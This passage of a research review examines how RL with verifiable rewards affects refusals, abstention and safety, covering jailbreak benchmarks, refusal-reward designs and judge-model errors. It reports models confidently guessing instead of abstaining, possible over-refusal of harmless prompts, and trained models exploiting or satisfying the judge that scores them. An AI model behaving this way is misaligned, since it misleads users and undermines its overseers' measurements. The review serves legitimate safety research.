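A stronger KL penalty may also do more to prevent new behaviour than to preserve old behaviour. *ARMOR* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-Math 7B until its validation score peaked, then continuing with KL penalties of various strengths tied to that checkpoint. Without a penalty the score fell immediately, and adding one did not give both stability and improvement. The paper's explanation is that the usual form of KL penalises new behaviour heavily but the loss of old behaviour lightly. If the reference model does something 20% of the time, never doing it again adds only log(1/0.8), or about 0.22 nats, to the KL divergence. The experiment concerned ways of solving maths problems,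 but the arithmetic would be the same for a refusal.

Ai2's models show no simple relation between the penalty and safety. OLMo 2 32B's safety score fell by about six points during RLVR with a penalty coefficient of 0.1. The four Olmo 3 models were trained without the penalty, and their changes in safety ranged from a small loss to a large gain. These results show that refusals can persist without the penalty, but they do not show that it is useless, because the recipes differ in many other ways.

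### The argument that RLVR has hidden costs

The position paper *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, by Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), accepts that RLVR works on maths and code but argues that developers overlook a "tax". Models attempt questions they should not answer, state wrong answers confidently and follow instructions less well. Their long reasoning also creates more opportunities for misuse and leaks of private data. The paper adds that this tax is neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR.

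Its own measurements concern factual questions. Qwen2.5 14B Instruct left 1,136 questions unanswered. A version trained with SFT on R1's reasoning left 102, and a reasoning model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning left 103. At 32B the three figures were 2,492, 76 and 63. On questions that all the models of a given size attempted, accuracy hardly improved. Almost all of the fall in abstention therefore appears with SFT on reasoning, before any reinforcement learning.

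DeepSeek's large models look more favourable to the paper's claim, since V3 left 480 questions unanswered and R1 only 81, but R1 also went through SFT and training on preference rewards. More attempts do not always come with worse calibration. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.60 for the 14B Instruct model to 0.68 for the 14B model trained with reinforcement learning, but it fell from 0.50 for V3 to 0.32 for R1.

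Tu and colleagues cite studies in which long reasoning, or rewards only for the final answer, made models worse at keeping to a format. They also cite the paper that introduced IFBench, which found that RLVR can improve precise instruction following. Olmo 3's results fit the second finding, because its training mix rewards checkable constraints and its IFBench scores rose. Instruction following seems to get worse when the reward doesn't check for it.

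The safety argument is that reasoning models in general are often easy to jailbreak, and that long visible reasoning can expose private or harmful material. It does not rest on tests of the same model before and after RLVR. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of the part about reasoning, because it tested four Qwen3 models with written reasoning on and off. Each model had the same weights in both modes, so differences in training cannot explain the results.

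| Qwen3 size | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on | Unsafe reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | 43.2% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | 33.4% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | 17.2% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning raised the share of unsafe final answers at every model size, although the increase at 8B could have been due to chance. The reasoning itself often contained harmful help, which anyone running an open model can read. Tu and colleagues are probably right that long reasoning makes models less safe. Reinforcement learning has this effect to the extent that it makes models reason at length, and SFT on another model's reasoning can have it without any reinforcement learning.

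### Learning not to say "I don't know"

The position paper's strongest claim is that refusal rates "often collapse" after RLVR. The claim is based on *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* by Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), who measured whether models decline unanswerable questions and did not test any harmful requests.

The researchers started from 40,307 competition maths problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini make unanswerable versions, for example by deleting a necessary number or making it vague. One original problem gives the length of a speech and the ideal number of words per minute, and asks for a suitable number of words, which can't be worked out without the length. Two of the researchers checked 300 samples from each of two candidate models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, and judged about 87% of o3-mini's to be properly unanswerable, against 67% of GPT-4o's. They added an instruction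 to every question telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer.

The researchers then trained four models with 200 steps of PPO on the ordinary, answerable problems: Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, Qwen2.5 7B, its Instruct version and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They tested each model on 246 of the new unanswerable problems, 600 unanswerable word problems written by people (UMWP) and 1,032 factual questions with no answer (SelfAware). Qwen2.5 7B Instruct declined 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% afterwards. After training, no model declined more than 16% of the questions on any of the three tests, and most declined about 1% or less.

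The reward explains this. Every training problem had an answer, so "I don't know" always scored 0, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right scored 0.05 on average. Training therefore pushed the model to always give an answer, even though the prompts explicitly allowed it to say "I don't know".

Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarding "I don't know" on those, largely reversed the effect in three of the four models.

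| Model | UMWP, ordinary training | UMWP, 10% unanswerable | SelfAware, ordinary training | SelfAware, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The smallest model needed a mix with 30% unanswerable problems before it declined reliably.

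This reward inherently causes some loss of accuracy. Suppose a problem gives no clue whether it has an answer, and a share $q$ of such problems do not. Saying "I don't know" earns $q$ on average, and an attempt that would be right with probability $p$ on an answerable problem earns $(1-q)p$. With $q$ at 10%, declining earns more whenever $p$ is below about 11%, so the model should also stop attempting the hardest solvable problems. Accuracy did fall more on the 2023 AMC competition, by 3 to 10 points, than on GSM8K, where the largest fall was 5 points.

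The SelfAware results may exaggerate the improvement. After training only on maths, models declined up to 99% of unanswerable factual questions, but all the answerable questions in the evaluation were maths. A model that answered "I don't know" to every factual question would therefore score 100% on SelfAware, and nothing else in the study would reveal the mistake.

### Why the results differ

Cho and colleagues and Shi and colleagues each trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on maths with a correctness reward. In the study by Cho and colleagues, the share of harmful answers rose from 14.5% to 16.9%. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the model lost nearly three quarters of its correct abstentions on UMWP. Neither the starting model nor the KL penalty can explain the difference, because both studies started from the same model and Shi and colleagues, who found the larger loss, used a KL coefficient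 of 0.001, ten times that of the other study.

The two findings are compatible because they measure different behaviours, only one of which training directly affected. The model could abstain on any training problem, but abstaining never earned a reward. Refusing to help with a crime was never a relevant answer to a maths problem, so the reward had no direct effect on it. The findings are easy to confuse because "refusal" can mean either behaviour. Since a model can lose one and keep the other, a safety evaluation needs to test both.

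On harmful requests, the effect of RLVR depended on the starting model. It made a maths base model safer and an Instruct model slightly less safe. Training may have pulled both towards some ordinary way of answering questions, but this is only a guess, since Cho and colleagues did not examine what changed in the answers.

The training prompts probably matter too. Including harmful requests with checkable constraints would let the reward affect refusals directly, as including unanswerable problems does for abstention. None of the runs in these two studies included such requests, so they provide little evidence about a mix like Tülu 3's, in which half of the prompts for the 8B model tested constraints.

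### Rewarding refusals directly

Developers can include refusals in the reward to counter any erosion caused by leaving them out. *AlphaAlign*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), requires only that each prompt be labelled harmful or harmless. The model must write an assessment of the request's safety before giving its final answer. A program checks the format and searches the final answer for standard refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I can't comply".

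$$R = \begin{cases} r_f F + r_a V & \text{if the prompt is harmful}\\ r_f F - r_a V + H & \text{if it is harmless}\end{cases}$$

$F$ is 1 if the format is right, $V$ is 1 if the response is a refusal, and $r_f$ and $r_a$ are weights. If both weights were 1, a well-formatted refusal would score 2 on a harmful prompt and 0 on a harmless one, while a well-formatted answer would score 1 on a harmful prompt and at least 1 on a harmless one. The change of sign guards against over-refusal, because a model that refused everything would lose reward on the harmless half of a balanced set.

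The term $H$ rewards helpfulness. A reward model scores a group of answers to the same harmless prompt, and answers that score above the group's average receive a bonus unless they are refusals. General ability was worse without this term. The method therefore combines a rule-based reward with a learned preference reward in a single stage. The published objective has no KL penalty.

Fewer than 200 training steps reduced the share of harmful WildGuardTest requests that got through from 27.1% to 0.3% for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, and from 14.0% to 2.4% for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Accuracy on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose by 2.4 points in each of two 3B models and fell by 3.2 points in the 7B model. An SFT method that taught safety reasoning lowered this accuracy by 7 to 14 points.

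The Qwen models kept their reasoning ability, and their GSM8K scores rose by 4.4 points for the 3B model and 2.9 for the 7B model. Llama's score fell by 8.3 points, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the method avoids a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a group that overlaps with the previous one, applied a similar reward to reasoning models in *Self-ReSET*. A response earns 1 if it is safe and, when the prompt is harmless, also not a refusal. Otherwise it earns 0. They trained with the DAPO algorithm on 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts, again with no KL term in the published objective.

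The new element is training the model to recover from mistakes. While the model reasons, a guard model labels each partial text as safe or unsafe. If it labels two in a row unsafe, the program cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe point and stores the shortened text. Training later restarts from that point and rewards the model if it still reaches a safe answer. The program discards the oldest stored texts so that the mistakes stay close to those the current model makes.

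The next table separates the effect of the reward from that of the recovery practice. Each cell gives the starting model's score, the score after plain DAPO with the safety reward, and the score after Self-ReSET. WildJailbreak and Fortress measure safe responses to disguised harmful requests, and XSTest here measures compliance with harmless ones.

| Starting model | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest | AIME 2024 |
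|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B trained on R1's outputs | 48.1 / 70.5 / 91.3 | 49.6 / 66.4 / 82.4 | 91.2 / 95.2 / 96.4 | 51.9 / 50.2 / 52.9 |
| Llama 8B trained on R1's outputs | 48.8 / 87.8 / 94.6 | 48.0 / 74.2 / 87.7 | 96.4 / 91.2 / 98.4 | 44.4 / 46.5 / 47.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.0 / 82.8 / 95.1 | 48.9 / 62.7 / 77.2 | 98.8 / 98.5 / 96.4 | 60.0 / 60.0 / 62.3 |

Plain reinforcement learning on labelled prompts produced much of the gain with almost no loss in maths performance. The Fortress scores are better evidence than the WildJailbreak scores, because some of the training prompts came from WildJailbreak's training set. By comparison, SFT on 1,000 examples of safety reasoning lowered Qwen3 8B's AIME score from 60.0 to 46.0 and its XSTest score from 98.8 to 87.6. This again fits the pattern that training a model on its own answers disturbs its other abilities less.

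Both methods train on safety after a model has acquired its other skills. They show that a model can keep its maths ability through reinforcement learning on refusals, whereas Ai2's recipe raises the question of whether refusals survive reinforcement learning on maths and code. Mixing labelled safety prompts into the maths and code run would test whether the reward can preserve refusals while the model learns to reason.

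Training with a safety reward does not always make a model safer. Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with GRPO on 800 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, using a system prompt that told it to refuse harmful requests. The reward was high during training, but when they removed the system prompt for testing, 15.2% of responses were unsafe, compared with 15.4% before training. Accuracy on 200 maths problems fell from 93.0% to 88.0%. The model may have refused so consistently with the system prompt that GRPO had few differences in reward to learn from. Another method, which tries random changes to the weights and keeps the model near its starting point, reduced the unsafe share to 9.9% with only 30 prompts. However, it used different data and many more rollouts, so the result does not show which algorithm is better.

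### A classifier in place of a verifier

A maths verifier's mistakes are mostly about notation, and a person can settle any dispute. A safety reward depends on judgement, both in labelling the prompt and in assessing the answer, so it is "verifiable" only in the sense that a program can compute it.

AlphaAlign's string matching takes little compute and is consistent, but it checks only wording. It would count an answer that apologised and then gave dangerous instructions as a refusal, and would miss a polite refusal in unfamiliar words. The reward also cannot favour a response that withholds the harmful part of a request and helps with the rest. Self-ReSET's reward can, since it accepts any safe response to a harmful prompt, but this requires judging the content. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) also has a model score the reasoning, with rewards for correctly concluding that a harmless prompt deserves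 an answer. Richer rewards like these depend more on the judge, so the trained model has more chances to exploit the judge's errors.

Those errors can change a ranking. On the SORRY-Bench collection of harmful requests, Latif and colleagues' judge rated 5.7% of Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct's answers unsafe, slightly more than for any of three commercial models (3.4% to 5.5%). The benchmark's own judge gave the small model the lowest rate, 13.1%, compared with 17.0% to 23.2% for the commercial models. A judge's labels can also be inconsistent. In 41 of VibeThinker's 1,600 test responses before safety training, the judge labelled the final answer unsafe but the complete response, which contained that answer, safe.

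Using the same judge for training and testing hides such problems. Latif and colleagues acknowledge doing this, and AlphaAlign's evaluation begins with the refusal matcher that set its training rewards. An improvement measured this way may come partly from the model learning to satisfy the judge, and checks by independent classifiers and human readers would show how much.

### The missing comparison with a preference stage

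No published study appears to have measured harmlessness after RLVR both with and without a prior preference stage. The closest evidence comes from Olmo 3's public checkpoints.

Latif and colleagues tested twelve of them at 7B parameters. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench and 35.4% of those in AILuminate.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
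| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches, and reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench. Instruct's unsafe rate on AILuminate rose between its SFT and final checkpoints, which agrees with the small fall in Ai2's own safety score, although the two evaluations use different prompts and judges.

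The RL-Zero models, which had neither SFT nor DPO, gave unsafe answers at widely different rates depending on their training task. On SORRY-Bench, the model trained on maths gave 35.1% unsafe answers, close to the base model's rate. The rate was 10.3% for the model trained on instruction following and 55.7% for the one trained on general chat. A low rate does not necessarily mean that a model refuses, because the judge counts only substantive help as unsafe and would count a muddled answer as safe. These models also differ from Think and Instruct in far more than the missing preference stage.

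*What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) reports a more favourable effect of DPO in Olmo 3.1 32B. The test prompts contained examples of an assistant complying with harmless requests. After SFT, the model was more likely to comply with a harmful request when the prompt contained more of these examples. This effect was no longer detectable after DPO. It remained undetectable after RLVR, which also lowered harmful compliance further. DPO may therefore make refusals less dependent on context, even if it makes them slightly less frequent. But every RLVR model in this test had already been through DPO, so the results cannot show what RLVR would do without it.

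Ettinger and colleagues have already trained two 7B models that could be used to answer the question, one with DPO before reinforcement learning and one without, but they reported no safety benchmarks for that comparison. Researchers could test both models on disguised harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and unanswerable questions without further training.
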